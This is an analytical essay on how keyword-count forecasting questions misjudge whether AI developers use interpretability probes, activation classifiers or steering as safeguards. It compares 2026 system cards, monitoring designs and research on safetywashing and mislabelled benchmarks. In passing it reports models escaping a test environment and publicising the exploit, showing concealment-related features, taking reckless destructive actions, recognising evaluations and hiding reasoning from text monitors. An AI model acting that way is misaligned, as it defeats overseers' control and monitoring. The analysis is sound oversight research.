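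**A study instead of a safeguard.** *Before release, we used probes to check whether the model could tell that it was being tested.* Probes are a real tool and are correctly named here, but the researchers used them to study the model, and nothing in the sentence suggests that a probe monitors users' conversations. Whether this is a false YES depends on what the question's author wanted to know. She was asking about the safety of models in public use, so it is a false YES for her. The same sentence would be good evidence if she had been asking how developers test their models.

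The resolver can catch the denial, the citation and the unusual sense of the word in seconds by reading the sentence around the keyword. She can't catch a renamed classifier that way, because *Our safety probe screens every response* would read the same if the probe were genuine. She needs a description of the classifier's input, which the card may not contain.

### Words said in order to settle the question

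Somebody who knows that a question counts a word can also use that word on purpose. On October 30, 2025, Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, was finishing a call with investors and analysts about the company's quarterly results. Users of Polymarket and its rival Kalshi had bet on which words would come up during the call. Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) puts the bets at $84,000 and explains that such "mention markets" depend on what people say in public, not on earnings or prices.

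Armstrong said he had been a little distracted because he was tracking the prediction market on what Coinbase would say. He then said he wanted to "add here the words Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and web3" before the call ended. According to DL News' *Coinbase CEO concludes earnings call by swaying prediction markets*, Kalshi's market had a volume of just over $80,000 and Polymarket's less than $4,000. Armstrong wrote afterwards that it was fun and happened spontaneously when a colleague posted a link in the chat.

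It was unclear whether he or other employees had placed bets. A Coinbase spokesperson told DL News that internal controls prohibit staff from taking part in prediction markets about the company. Legal Sports Report notes that Kalshi's rules bar anyone who can influence an outcome from trading on it. Such rules only restrict who may bet, so an executive with no money at stake can still settle other people's bets by talking.

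Armstrong needed only a few seconds to do this, and he didn't have to say anything false, because reciting five words makes no claim about Coinbase's business. This matters for system cards, because a developer's lawyers might well strike out a false claim that a text classifier reads activations, but would have no such reason to object to *We remain interested in interpretability, probes and steering*. That sentence contains one of each keyword, so it meets the criterion by itself.

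The case involves one executive in another industry who joked about a market he happened to be watching, so it isn't evidence that AI developers write system cards with forecasting questions in mind. To do the same, a developer would have to know about the question and care how it resolved. Several people would probably also read a sentence in a system card before publication, whereas nobody could review a spontaneous remark at the end of a call.

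It is also debatable whether the Coinbase bets resolved wrongly. The markets were explicitly about which words would be said on the call, and Armstrong said them. The result would mislead only someone who took it as evidence of something else, such as a plan to expand Coinbase's staking business. The invented question's author runs that risk because she wants to learn about safeguards.

### Routes to a false NO

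A word count can miss a relevant paper because writers can easily leave the word out, usually without thinking about it. Any criterion about activation probes should catch *Constitutional Classifiers++*, but the word "interpretability" appears nowhere in the paper, including its references and appendices. The closest match is "uninterpretable", which Cunningham and colleagues use twice, both times to describe attacks in which the model disguises its answer so well that nobody can understand it without the prompt. A resolver who searched for "interp" to catch every form of the word would also find "interpolate" in an appendix about training.

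Kramár and colleagues list "Interpretability" among their keywords, so a criterion requiring one appearance of that word would count Google's paper and exclude Anthropic's. The table compares the two papers on this search and two others.

| Search | Cunningham and colleagues | Kramár and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| "interpretability" | Nowhere in the paper | In the list of keywords |
| "probe", in the abstract | 1 | 9 |
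| "AI safety", in the abstract | 0 | 1, in a remark about automating research |

Adding "probe" to the list of keywords solves the problem for the full Anthropic paper, where the word appears throughout, but not for the abstract, where it appears once and a threshold of three would still give NO. A question that counts keywords "in the published description of the system" could therefore resolve either way if it doesn't specify which description.

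The threshold also creates false NOs. The sentence *A linear probe on the activations of the model serving the user screens all traffic* specifies the tool, the model and the share of traffic, which is nearly everything the question's author could want. But it contains only one keyword, so a card with no other mention fails, while the card with the sentence about chemistry students passes. Lowering the threshold to one would let this card pass, along with every card that mentions a keyword in passing.

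A developer can also describe the tool accurately without using any of the three keywords. Cunningham and colleagues introduce their probes as classifiers that "reuse representations already computed during model sampling", and Kramár and colleagues describe a small model trained on the "internal hidden states" of the model to be monitored. If either team had used only that description, a count would have found nothing. A count does find nothing in Anthropic's longer account of its cyber safeguards, which refers only to "safety classifiers".

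A longer list of keywords will catch more real probes, but each new word also brings false matches, and by the time the list catches nearly every real probe, nearly every system card will qualify. In the Anthropic paper, "internal" would catch a passage on "model internals", which the question's author wants to count. It would also catch the "internal model" from which the researchers built one of their text classifiers, where "internal" just means that the company has not released the model, and the "internal red-teaming datasets" they used to set a threshold. "Activations" is better, though ordinary text classifiers have activations too. "Representation" is the name for what a probe reads, but it also appears in discussions of how fairly a model portrays different groups of people.

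Some false NOs have causes other than word choice. The developer may describe its probe in the chapter on alignment instead of the one on safeguards, or put one line in the card and the details in a separate paper. The resolver's software may also miss a word split by a line break. The question's author can allow for all of these in the fine print, but not for a developer that runs a probe and publishes no description of it, because any question that relies on public documents must resolve NO in that case.

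### What the arXiv questions count

The closest real precedent is the set of questions in Metaculus' Forecasting AI Progress series about the number of e-prints on AI safety, interpretability or explainability. Metaculus lists 31 forecasters for the version that ended in February 2023. Forecasting closed on April 14, 2021, 22 months before the period ended. The median forecast of 1,464 was 21% above the final count of 1,211. That is not a large error for a forecast made so far ahead, and it could have happened with any search terms.

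The choice of search terms matters more for what the count measures. Suppose a resolver searches titles and abstracts for the three terms in the question's headline. She will include a paper on explaining a hospital's risk scores to its doctors, and one whose authors admit that their method trades interpretability for accuracy. She will miss papers that use "explainable", "interpretable" or "alignment" instead.

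She will also miss *Constitutional Classifiers++*, because neither its title nor its abstract contains any of the three terms. She will find the Gemini paper, but only because Kramár and colleagues end the abstract by writing that their experiments with an automated search show that "automating some AI safety research is already possible". The abstract doesn't contain "interpretability" either, and the keyword list isn't part of the abstract, so without that sentence the search would have missed both papers. Both date from January 2026, within the period covered by Metaculus' unresolved question on 2021 through 2026.

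Two papers hardly affect a total that forecasters put at about 7,000, and papers the search wrongly includes offset some of those it wrongly leaves out. If the search makes the same mistakes every year, the trend is still informative even though the totals are wrong. The trend becomes misleading when vocabulary changes, because the count then rises without any additional research. The count also combines three subjects, so a boom in explaining medical software would look the same as a boom in looking inside language models.

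The settled counts work out at about 560 papers a year in 2021 and 606 a year over the two years to February 2023. Metaculus forecasters estimate 14,500 for the ten years to February 2031, an average of 1,450 a year. If they are right, and if the language of system cards follows that of research papers, a threshold for mentions that looks demanding in 2026 will be easier to reach in 2028, whether or not the safeguards change.

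Papers can be counted by subject category instead of by word. The RAND Forecasting Initiative hosts a question on how many AI papers would appear on arXiv between July 1 and September 30, 2020. It counts a paper if its authors placed it in any of five categories: artificial intelligence, computer vision, computation and language, machine learning, and robotics. The answer was 10,808. Even this rule needed a clarification, issued nine days before the period ended, that a revised paper keeps its original submission date. Stray mentions don't affect a count by category, although authors still choose the categories. The method doesn't work for interpretability, because arXiv has no category for it and system cards have no standard categories.

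Another approach is to use words only to select documents, and then read them. In the play-money question *Will interpretability be commonplace in physics papers relying on machine learning*, an arXiv paper is relevant if its title or abstract contains "machine learning" or an equivalent. The question resolves YES if, during at least a month before the end of 2025, at least 80% of those papers used inherently interpretable methods or gave a significant portion of the text to explainability. "Significant" means at least a paragraph and a figure, which is a sensible guard against token mentions because a figure takes effort to make.

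The question also has a loophole, because many researchers regard a simple linear regression as inherently interpretable. A physics paper that fits a straight line to data and calls it machine learning may therefore count towards the 80%. If there are too many papers to assess, the resolver may use a representative sample, which is less accurate. With a sample of 50 papers and a true share near 80%, the standard error is about 6 percentage points, so a result of 76% or 84% would leave real doubt about the answer.

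### Why a yes-or-no threshold is more fragile than a count

Most Metaculus e-print questions ask for a number, but the invented question has only two possible answers. A search mistake that does little harm to a numerical answer can reverse the answer to the invented question.

Suppose Metaculus had asked whether *more than 1,200* e-prints would appear in the two years to February 2023. Forecasters put three quarters of their probability above 1,184, so they would have given it a probability of a little under 75%. With 1,211 papers, it would have resolved YES. But if a stricter search had removed 11 of them, less than 1% of the total, it would have resolved NO, and a forecaster who gave 75% would have gone from a good score to a poor one. In the numerical question, the same correction would move the answer from 1,211 to 1,200 and barely change anyone's score.

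A threshold of 500 would have avoided the problem, since no plausible search error could bring 1,211 below it, but hardly anyone would have learned much from the forecast. *Best practices for question writing* calls setting a threshold where there is little uncertainty "failed parameter tuning". A question writer who avoids this mistake will set the threshold close to the count she expects, where a small error is most likely to change the answer.

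In the invented question, the numbers are much smaller. Three mentions are enough for a card to count, and two developers with such cards are enough for the question to resolve, so a few sentences can decide the outcome. Errors also add up instead of averaging out, because any card published before the deadline can meet the criterion.

To see how much this matters, suppose the question covered only steering, and that no developer will be steering a live model by the end of 2028. Suppose also that each of the five named developers publishes eight system cards in that time, and that any one card has a 3% chance of reaching three mentions for a bad reason. If the cards are independent, the chance that a given developer meets the criterion at least once is

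q = 1 − 0.97⁸ ≈ 0.22

and the chance that at least two of the five do so is

1 − (1 − q)⁵ − 5q(1 − q)⁴ ≈ 0.30

An error rate of 3% per card gives a 30% chance of a false YES if the cards are independent, which they would not be. Developers copy passages from one card to the next, which lowers the figure because it leaves fewer separate chances for an error. A fashion for the word "steering" would raise the figure, since two developers would be more likely to both use it.

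If a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that two of these developers will really adopt steering, and assumes the count would detect it, her probability of YES should be 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.44. She would be answering the written question correctly, but anyone who read her 44% as a forecast of adoption would more than double her actual estimate. If the question resolved YES, there would be about a 55% chance (0.24/0.44) that two developers had not really adopted steering.

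Correcting a card later may not fix the count. The passage on "steering vectors" in Anthropic's Fable 5 card lasted about two days. That could be long enough for it to count if the question includes any card published before the deadline and the fine print doesn't specify which version of a card to use.

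## What the words refer to in recent system cards

The 3% error rate in that calculation was invented. Developers' 2026 safety documents better show what the words refer to in practice. Developers often use the right word for a real tool, but they use that tool to examine the model before release and never run it on users' conversations.

### Five stages of use

Developers use probes and steering at several points in a model's life. A passage about either can report:

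- a research finding, which is a result about how a model works, with no release decision resting on it
- a pre-release audit, in which the developer or an outside group examines a particular model before users get it
- training, in which the tool watches or influences a model whose weights are still changing
- a silent trial, in which the tool processes real traffic but doesn't act on it
- a live safeguard, which does act on it

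An audit informs a developer's decisions about a model. For example, if auditors find signs in a model's activations that it recognises when it is being tested, even when it writes nothing about it, the developer can delay the release, train the model further or publish a warning. The auditors' probe does nothing after release when somebody asks for help with a nerve agent. A live safeguard acts on each such request, so it has to be fast and use little compute. Attackers can try thousands of prompts against it, and its false alarms interrupt people who have done nothing wrong.

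Auditors can tolerate far more false alarms than a live safeguard can. *Section 4b*, a page of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a pipeline that sampled transcripts from the model's training and looked for sparse-autoencoder features linked to concepts such as deception and distress. It flagged transcripts where a feature reached the 99th percentile, then grouped and filtered them. If the percentile comes from the transcripts themselves, each feature will flag about one in a hundred, however well the model behaves. That rate is reasonable for finding transcripts worth reading, but a live safeguard that stopped one exchange in a hundred would drive customers away. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* flagged one in 2,000.

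An audit that keeps a dangerous model off the market may still protect people better than any live safeguard could. If the invented question's author thinks audits should count, she can write that into the criteria, and the question would then probably resolve YES much sooner.

### Anthropic's audits and its live probe

In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview with a section titled "White-box analyses of model internals". White-box methods use what happens inside a model, whereas black-box methods use only its inputs and outputs. One subsection covers monitoring internal activations on transcripts from reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. "Monitoring" here applies to these training transcripts, not to users' conversations.

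*White-Box Interpretability*, from the same set of notes, describes the main tool as a sparse autoencoder trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. To find which features mattered for a response, the researchers used gradient attributions, which estimate how much a small change in each feature would affect the output.

These tools helped Anthropic examine some alarming episodes. The Institute for Security and Technology reports in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that an earlier version of the model escaped a constrained environment and then publicised the exploit on public websites. It adds that Anthropic's interpretability tools found features related to concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion. Such features are evidence about whether an action was a mistake or something worse, which a transcript alone may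 not show. The strength of this evidence depends on how accurate the labels are, since researchers name a feature after the texts that activate it, and it may respond to other things too.

Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic's researchers also examined the model's activations for signs that it recognised an evaluation without writing so. They then suppressed those internal representations to see whether its behaviour changed. If the model behaves worse with them suppressed, its good test results were partly an effect of being tested. The experiment reads activations and then steers them, both as part of the audit.

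The notes titled *Claude Mythos Preview* also mention "emotion probes", which Anthropic used to compare how negatively successive models represent their own circumstances. The passages about this model use "interpretability", "probes", "activations" and "white-box" in their technical senses, and none describes a live safeguard.

More passages of this kind are likely. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 uses the same section title and cites the Mythos Preview card as precedent for its "white-box probing techniques". Once a section becomes routine, its vocabulary recurs in every card, whether or not the safeguards change.

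Anthropic's June card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 uses the words for both audits and live safeguards. The summary reports an audit finding that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals, and that "interpretability analyses" indicate it is aware these are transgressive. Elsewhere, the card describes a live safeguard, a probe that screens traffic for harmful cyber requests. A resolver who searched only for "interpretability" would find the audit and could easily miss the probe.

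A card can also cover two products with different safeguards. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 under a single card on September 1, but only Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has the additional safeguards for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The summary calls them only "additional safeguards", so a resolver has to read the detailed description to learn what they take as input, and then check which product that description applies to.

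### OpenAI's activation classifiers

*GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a live safeguard that reads the model's internal activations, but calls it an "activation classifier" rather than interpretability. The classifier monitors patterns in the activations while the model generates a response. If the patterns indicate that harmful content may be coming, the system pauses the text on its way to the user while a separate check examines the content, then blocks the response or lets it continue. OpenAI first deployed this safeguard for two models of the previous generation, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, and uses it for higher-risk cases.

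This meets the test for an activation probe because the input is the monitored model's activations from the forward pass that serves the user. OpenAI doesn't name the layers, but it says it trains and tunes the classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models. This supports the description of them as activation classifiers, since a developer can reuse a text classifier on the next model with little change. OpenAI, for example, still uses an updated version of the topical classifiers from GPT-5.5 and earlier releases.

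Those older classifiers work alongside the new ones. A first tier of fast classifiers, some based on activations, checks all conversations for content about biological and chemical risks or cybersecurity. If any of them flags the content, it goes to a second model that reasons about OpenAI's policy and can block the response. In Anthropic's design in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, by contrast, the probe alone decides which exchanges the text classifier sees.

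The difference affects how much each system relies on activations. Suppose a probe misses 10% of harmful exchanges and a topical text classifier also misses 10%. If their mistakes are independent and either can flag an exchange, only 1% get past both. If the probe screens alone, at least 10% get through. Real mistakes overlap, so the gain would be smaller. OpenAI could switch off its activation classifiers and still have a first tier, while Anthropic would have to replace its probe.

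OpenAI does use the word "probe" in the card, for other things. The letters appear at least four times:

- Attackers in a test of multi-turn jailbreaks can "probe the model".
- OpenAI uses "probes to identify refusals" when it tests biological and chemical knowledge.
- Models in a software test can "probe the supplied binaries".
- Outside testers were able to "probe likely weak points" in the safeguards.

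Only the second of these could be an activation probe, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it reads activations or answers. Either way, it is a good example of a tool that informs a decision. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers so that a model doesn't look ignorant for declining to help. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63% without this adjustment and 90% with it, against a threshold of 80%. OpenAI concluded that the model should be treated as highly capable in this domain, partly because it scored above the threshold on three of the four tests, which would have been two without the adjustment.

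Astra also has a misalignment monitor, which looks for actions the user didn't authorise and can pause or end a conversation. It reads the model's chain of thought, actions, inputs and outputs, so it is a text classifier. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI lists "activation monitoring" among the alternatives it is investigating. One reason to look for alternatives is that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than its predecessor's did. Text monitors also have little to read when a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that Astra can solve maths problems of about 31 minutes' difficulty this way, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warned that the estimate may be inflated if the model had seen the problems before.

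In August OpenAI described a new monitoring setup for its internal use of models and its training runs, which starts with activation classifiers. The card's account of the public misalignment monitor mentions only text, but OpenAI also describes that monitor as similar to the internal one, so a resolver might infer that it reads activations too. Internal use is also hard to place in the five stages. The safeguard acts on real work as it happens, but the work belongs to employees and training runs, so it isn't a live safeguard for users.

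### What a count finds in three OpenAI documents

OpenAI published two shorter accounts of Astra's safety in the same week as the card. *Path to Astra* (2026), from September 1, mentions in one sentence that OpenAI added activation classifiers for GPT-5.6 to detect cyber abuse, but it doesn't explain what "activation" means. *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on September 3, has a paragraph on misalignment monitoring but doesn't mention activation classifiers, so someone who read only the overview would conclude that Astra's monitors read only text.

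The table gives the number of mentions in both documents and in section 10.2 of the card, which is titled "Safeguards".

| Word | OpenAI, post of September 1 | OpenAI, overview | OpenAI, section 10.2 | Mentions describing a live safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| interpretability | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| probe or probes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| steering | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| activations | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| white-box | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

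The invented question requires three mentions of "probe", and section 10.2 has only one, about the outside testers, so the card fails. But section 10.2 is part of a longer chapter on preparedness. If a resolver counts the whole chapter and accepts the plural, she will find three mentions, and the card passes. Those mentions are about a refusal detector, some software binaries and the testers. Neither count includes the activation classifiers.

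All three mentions of "activations" describe the live safeguard, which makes it look like a much better keyword, but two of them are probably slips. They are in the phrases "activations patterns" and "activations classifiers", and OpenAI writes "activation classifiers" everywhere else in the section. Correcting them would reduce the count from three to one without making the description any less informative. Searching for "activation" in any form finds six mentions in section 10.2, all about the same system.

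The card's appendices make counting harder still. OpenAI added two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on September 22, and refers readers to the GPT-5.6 card for a full description of their safeguards. Activation classifiers may therefore protect users of these models too, but a resolver would have to open another document to find out.

### Google's cards and Google's paper

The invented question asks about system cards, but Google calls its documents model cards. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, describes them as simple, structured overviews of how a model was designed and evaluated. Most resolvers would treat model cards and system cards as equivalent, but a forecaster who loses points over it could fairly object.

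The index also lists 16 cards for Gemini models dated 2026, twice as many as the earlier calculation assumed for each developer through the end of 2028. If each card has the same 3% chance of an error, 16 cards raise the probability that a developer qualifies at least once for a bad reason from 22% to 39%. Google's cards may be short enough that 3% is too high.

Google DeepMind's August card, *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, shows how little such a document can reveal about a safeguard. In the passage on known limitations, Google writes that it has recently "strengthened the mitigations across Frontier Safety" and refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for more about limitations. Kramár and colleagues also use the word "mitigation" for Google's probes, in a paper they present as a case study for developers who want to use probes against misuse in production. But Google's sentence is no evidence for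 or against a probe, because the strengthened mitigations could include one or could equally be better refusal training or a new text classifier.

Google's clearest claim to be running a live probe is in a research paper by Kramár and colleagues. A forecasting question that accepts only system cards could exclude it, even though the paper gives far more technical detail than most cards do.

In the index, the Gemini 4 Argon card is dated October 13, 2026, and the Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash card is dated November 5. A resolver working at the end of 2026 should start with these two cards. She should also save copies, because the index gives one "published or updated" date per card and doesn't show what changed.

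### Steering in models that serve users

Steering appears in these documents mainly as an experiment. Akulakov's *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning* reports second-hand that steering the model's internals towards positive emotions such as peacefulness reduced the deliberation in its written reasoning and increased destructive actions. If this test result holds up, it gives developers a reason to be careful about steering models in public use. A vector chosen to change a model's mood could also change how safely it acts, and the developer might not notice until users had encountered the side effect.

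The word "steering" can also appear in passages that don't describe anyone steering a model. The notes in *Claude Mythos Preview* summarise automated interviews about the model's welfare. One recurring theme in its answers was autonomy, with "feature steering" as the example. If Anthropic used the same phrase in the card, a search for "steering" would return a passage about the model's interview answers.

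A search found no current, plain statement by a developer that it uses activation steering as a safeguard in a model served to users. The closest was a passage on steering vectors that Anthropic withdrew from its Fable 5 card. This is only weak evidence that developers don't use steering this way, since one could steer a public model without outsiders noticing.

OpenAI trained Astra with a second, more cautious refusal boundary, which it can switch on for accounts it considers high-risk. It describes the boundary as a product of training and doesn't mention overwriting activations. A resolver might still be tempted to count this as steering, because it makes the same model stricter for certain users. But OpenAI could have done this simply by training the model to follow an instruction that appears only for those accounts, which would be steering by prompt.

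### The passages by stage

The table sorts a selection of the passages. It isn't a count of how often each developer uses a word.

| Phrase | Document | Sense | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Steering model internals toward positive emotions" | akulakov, on Mythos Preview | Altering activations in a test | Research finding |
| "White-box analyses of model internals" | Anthropic, Mythos Preview card | Examining features and activations | Pre-release audit |
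| "Emotion probes" | *Claude Mythos Preview*, notes | Reading activations to assess welfare | Pre-release audit |
| "our interpretability analyses indicate that it is aware" | Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card | Using internals to interpret behaviour | Pre-release audit |
| "We use probes to identify refusals" | OpenAI, Astra card | Refusal detector, mechanism not stated | Pre-release audit |
| "inspect and probe the supplied binaries" | OpenAI, Astra card | Ordinary English | None, since it names no tool |
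| "monitoring of internal activations on reinforcement learning transcripts" | Anthropic, Mythos Preview card | Searching training transcripts by feature | Training |
| "starting with activation classifiers" | OpenAI, August post | Detectors that inspect a model's internals | Training and internal use |
| "methods based on activation monitoring" | OpenAI, Astra card | Possible future monitor | None yet |
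| "steering vectors" | Anthropic, original Fable 5 card | Altering activations | Possible live safeguard, withdrawn |
| "Claude's internal activations" | Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card | Input of a probe for cyber misuse | Live safeguard |
| "activation classifiers monitor patterns in the model's internal activations" | OpenAI, Astra card | Activation probe under another name | Live safeguard |

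None of these phrases comes from a silent trial. The clearest example, Anthropic's shadow deployment, is in a research paper instead.

The part of the document where a term appears usually indicates which stage it refers to. "White-box" and "interpretability" appear in the assessment of the model, while both companies describe live safeguards in passages about misuse, where they write about activations. Searching for keywords based on the name of the research field will therefore tend to turn up audits rather than live safeguards.

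### Would the opening question already resolve YES?

Whether the question resolves YES depends on which version the resolver applies. The headline version requires two leading developers' cards to mention interpretability, probes or steering as a safety measure. Anthropic's Fable 5 card does. OpenAI's card mentions probes that identify refusals, and a generous resolver could call these a safety measure because they stop OpenAI from underestimating a dangerous capability. She could then count OpenAI as the second developer and resolve YES, even though nobody outside OpenAI knows how the probes work, whereas a stricter resolver would wait.

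Under the fine print, Astra's card counts only if the resolver includes the whole chapter on preparedness. If she keeps to section 10.2, she needs a second developer, and Google's live probes don't count because the evidence for them is in a paper. The question would then stay open even though the event its author meant has arguably happened. It would probably still resolve YES by the end of 2028, because many more cards are to come and one of them could easily reach three mentions.

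A question about the mechanism would have a clearer answer. For example, the question of whether two leading developers' cards describe a live safeguard that takes the monitored model's activations as input would resolve YES, based on Anthropic's June 2026 card and OpenAI's September 2026 card. Both are the developers' own accounts, and Anthropic's counts only if "Claude" means the model serving the user, which is the natural reading. The same question about steering would remain open because no current statement supports a YES.

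A new question about probes would have to be about something developers haven't yet reported. OpenAI's misalignment monitor is a good candidate, because it currently reads text and OpenAI is investigating activation monitoring as an alternative. Counting the relevant terms in a system card wouldn't show whether OpenAI had made that switch, since they already refer to something else there.

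## Do developers relabel? Incentives and evidence

None of the 2026 documents discussed so far contains a known case of relabelling. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each report live detectors that read activations, and OpenAI calls its own by the plainer name "classifier". These reports are limited evidence against relabelling, because a card that called an output classifier a probe would read much like a card about a real probe. Even if all three accounts are accurate, a sample of three is not enough to show that relabelling is rare. If 63% of developers relabelled, there would still be a 5% chance that three out of three did not.

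Each requirement that excludes renamed classifiers also excludes some real probes whose developers disclose too little. A question's writer therefore needs some idea of how often developers would relabel, and why. Developers might want credit from customers, investors or regulators. Researchers might start using "interpretability" more broadly, and developers would then do the same in their system cards. Or someone might want to influence a forecast. The evidence is much stronger for some of these explanations than for others.

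### Safetywashing as an accusation

Adam Scholl (2022) proposed the word "safetywashing" in a post of the same name on the forum LessWrong. He modelled it on "greenwashing", which he illustrated with a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California. The oil company Chevron owns the preserve and spends little on it, but has spent many millions on television advertisements about it. Scholl expected something similar in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He thought that as the field attracted more money and attention, more people would have a reason to overstate how helpful their work was.

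A commenter replied that the term was already common among people working on AI ethics in 2018, so Scholl probably popularised it rather than coined it. *Beware safety-washing* (Vaintrob, 2023) lists tactics that companies might use, such as choosing a convenient idea of safety or passing off other desirable qualities as safety. The second tactic is the closest to relabelling, although the company would be renaming a goal rather than a method.

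These posts describe a motive well but offer little evidence of how often companies act on it. Scholl's one AI example was a company that wanted to train models to use every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". He had not spoken to anyone there and knew its plans only from its website. He had confirmed that Chevron's preserve and advertisements existed, but the spending figures seemed to come from a book hostile to the company, and he wrote that he would not be stunned if they were misleading.

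Relabelling is harder for outsiders to check than greenwashing, and that difference matters most to a resolver. Anyone can visit a butterfly preserve and see how small it is. Whether a classifier reads text or activations is also a plain fact, but only people inside the company can check it.

The motive also probably doesn't extend to the name of a classifier. A customer comparing two models will want to know how often their safeguards fail or block legitimate work, and calling a text classifier a probe changes neither rate. The word "interpretability" might impress an investor, but a developer can make the same impression by publishing real research, as Anthropic and Google do. The engineers who built the classifier would also have to keep quiet about a false name. The motive would be much stronger if a regulator or a large buyer began to require "interpretability-based safeguards" without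 defining them. For now, there is no direct evidence that any developer has renamed a classifier to win business, investment or approval.

### Mislabelled measurements

The best-known research on safetywashing concerns benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything other than how capable a model is. They used the term "safetywashing" more narrowly than Scholl, to mean presenting capability gains as safety gains.

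They analysed 27 base models and 26 chat models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions. They computed one capability score per model from its results on 12 benchmarks of general ability, including school mathematics, medical questions and common sense. The score is a weighted sum of those results, with the weights chosen to spread the models as far apart as possible. For chat models, the score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the 12 sets of results.

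They then took more than a dozen safety measures, arranged each so that a higher score meant a safer model, and calculated each measure's rank correlation with the capability score. A correlation of 1 means the two scores put the models in the same order, 0 means the orders are unrelated, and −1 means one order is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with each other at about 0.68 on average.

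| Benchmark | What it is meant to test | Correlation with capability, chat models |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not relying on stereotypes | −0.37 |
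| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventures | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |

On the first three, a developer could improve its "safety" result just by training a larger model. On the last, more capable models did worse. Ren and colleagues conclude that many safety benchmarks, but not all, track general capability, and that it is hard to guess in advance which ones do. The choice of formula also matters, since two common measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy had correlations with accuracy of 0.20 and 0.96 on the same questions.

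Their paper also contains the closest thing to an accusation against a named developer. Ren and colleagues write that Google DeepMind reported results on BBQ's second set of questions as a safety metric. In these questions the text supplies the answer. BBQ's designers included them as a contrast to the ambiguous questions, and results on them correlate with capability at 0.77. Ren and colleagues call the reporting a mistake and do not claim that anyone meant to mislead.

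Ren and colleagues provide evidence about mislabelled measurements. They did not examine any deployed safeguard, so their results cannot show that a developer has renamed a classifier, or how likely one is to do so. A benchmark's high correlation with capabilities also doesn't make its label false. More capable models may be better at recognising moral considerations, in which case ETHICS measures what its name suggests but adds little information beyond a capability test.

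### What later audits added

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept the designers said they were measuring, then checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked the models similarly. For concepts such as bias and refusal, they often didn't. The researchers caution that this may reflect the many meanings of "bias" rather than badly made tests.

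They also devised a "relabelling test" to check whether a benchmark would fit better under another heading. It takes the average strength of the benchmark's correlations with tests of the suspected concept, then subtracts the same average for tests of its official concept. For accuracy on BBQ, officially a test of bias, the result was 0.15 in favour of reasoning (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). In one BBQ question, the model is told only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and is then asked who is strong. A model that answers "John" may be prejudiced, or it may have missed that the text doesn't contain the answer.

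The study by Desai and colleagues is the closest measured parallel to relabelling in developers' own documents, because they found that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result reported with recent commercial models. They applied the test to two benchmarks they already suspected of being mislabelled, and both failed. A third, on excessive refusals, clearly belonged under its own heading. These results can't be used to estimate what share of benchmarks are mislabelled, let alone what share of safeguards are.

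*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), the other study, gives some reason for caution about the correlations themselves. It audited four benchmarks for AI agents, using up to 22 models. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and decides whether each is unsafe. Models' scores for recognising the harmless records had a correlation of 0.85 with general knowledge in the first nine models, but 0.16 with 20 models. A measure that also gave credit for catching unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71. Whether R-Judge looks like a capability test therefore depends on the measure and on the models in the sample.

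R-Judge also shows how a score can reward something with no content. Its headline metric, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time scores

F1 = 2π/(1 + π)

With π = 0.527, this comes to 0.69, which Wang and colleagues found was higher than the value for five of the 21 real models. A paragraph about interpretability copied into every system card would similarly inflate a keyword count.

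Outsiders found all these problems because they could run the models and recompute the scores. They can't do that with a safeguard because they can't access the classifier's input, so a question's author would learn little about system cards from a benchmark error rate, even a good one. As with benchmarks, though, labels in system cards can be wrong for years without anyone lying, and developers will keep using a convenient label after its designers have explained its limits.

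### How the meaning of "interpretability" has widened

There is much better evidence for drift. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) identified four uses of "mechanistic" in interpretability research. The narrowest technical use requires a causal claim about the model, while a broader one covers any exploration of its internals. The word can also refer to a particular community of researchers, or to the whole field of interpretability. According to a footnote in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the community still has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

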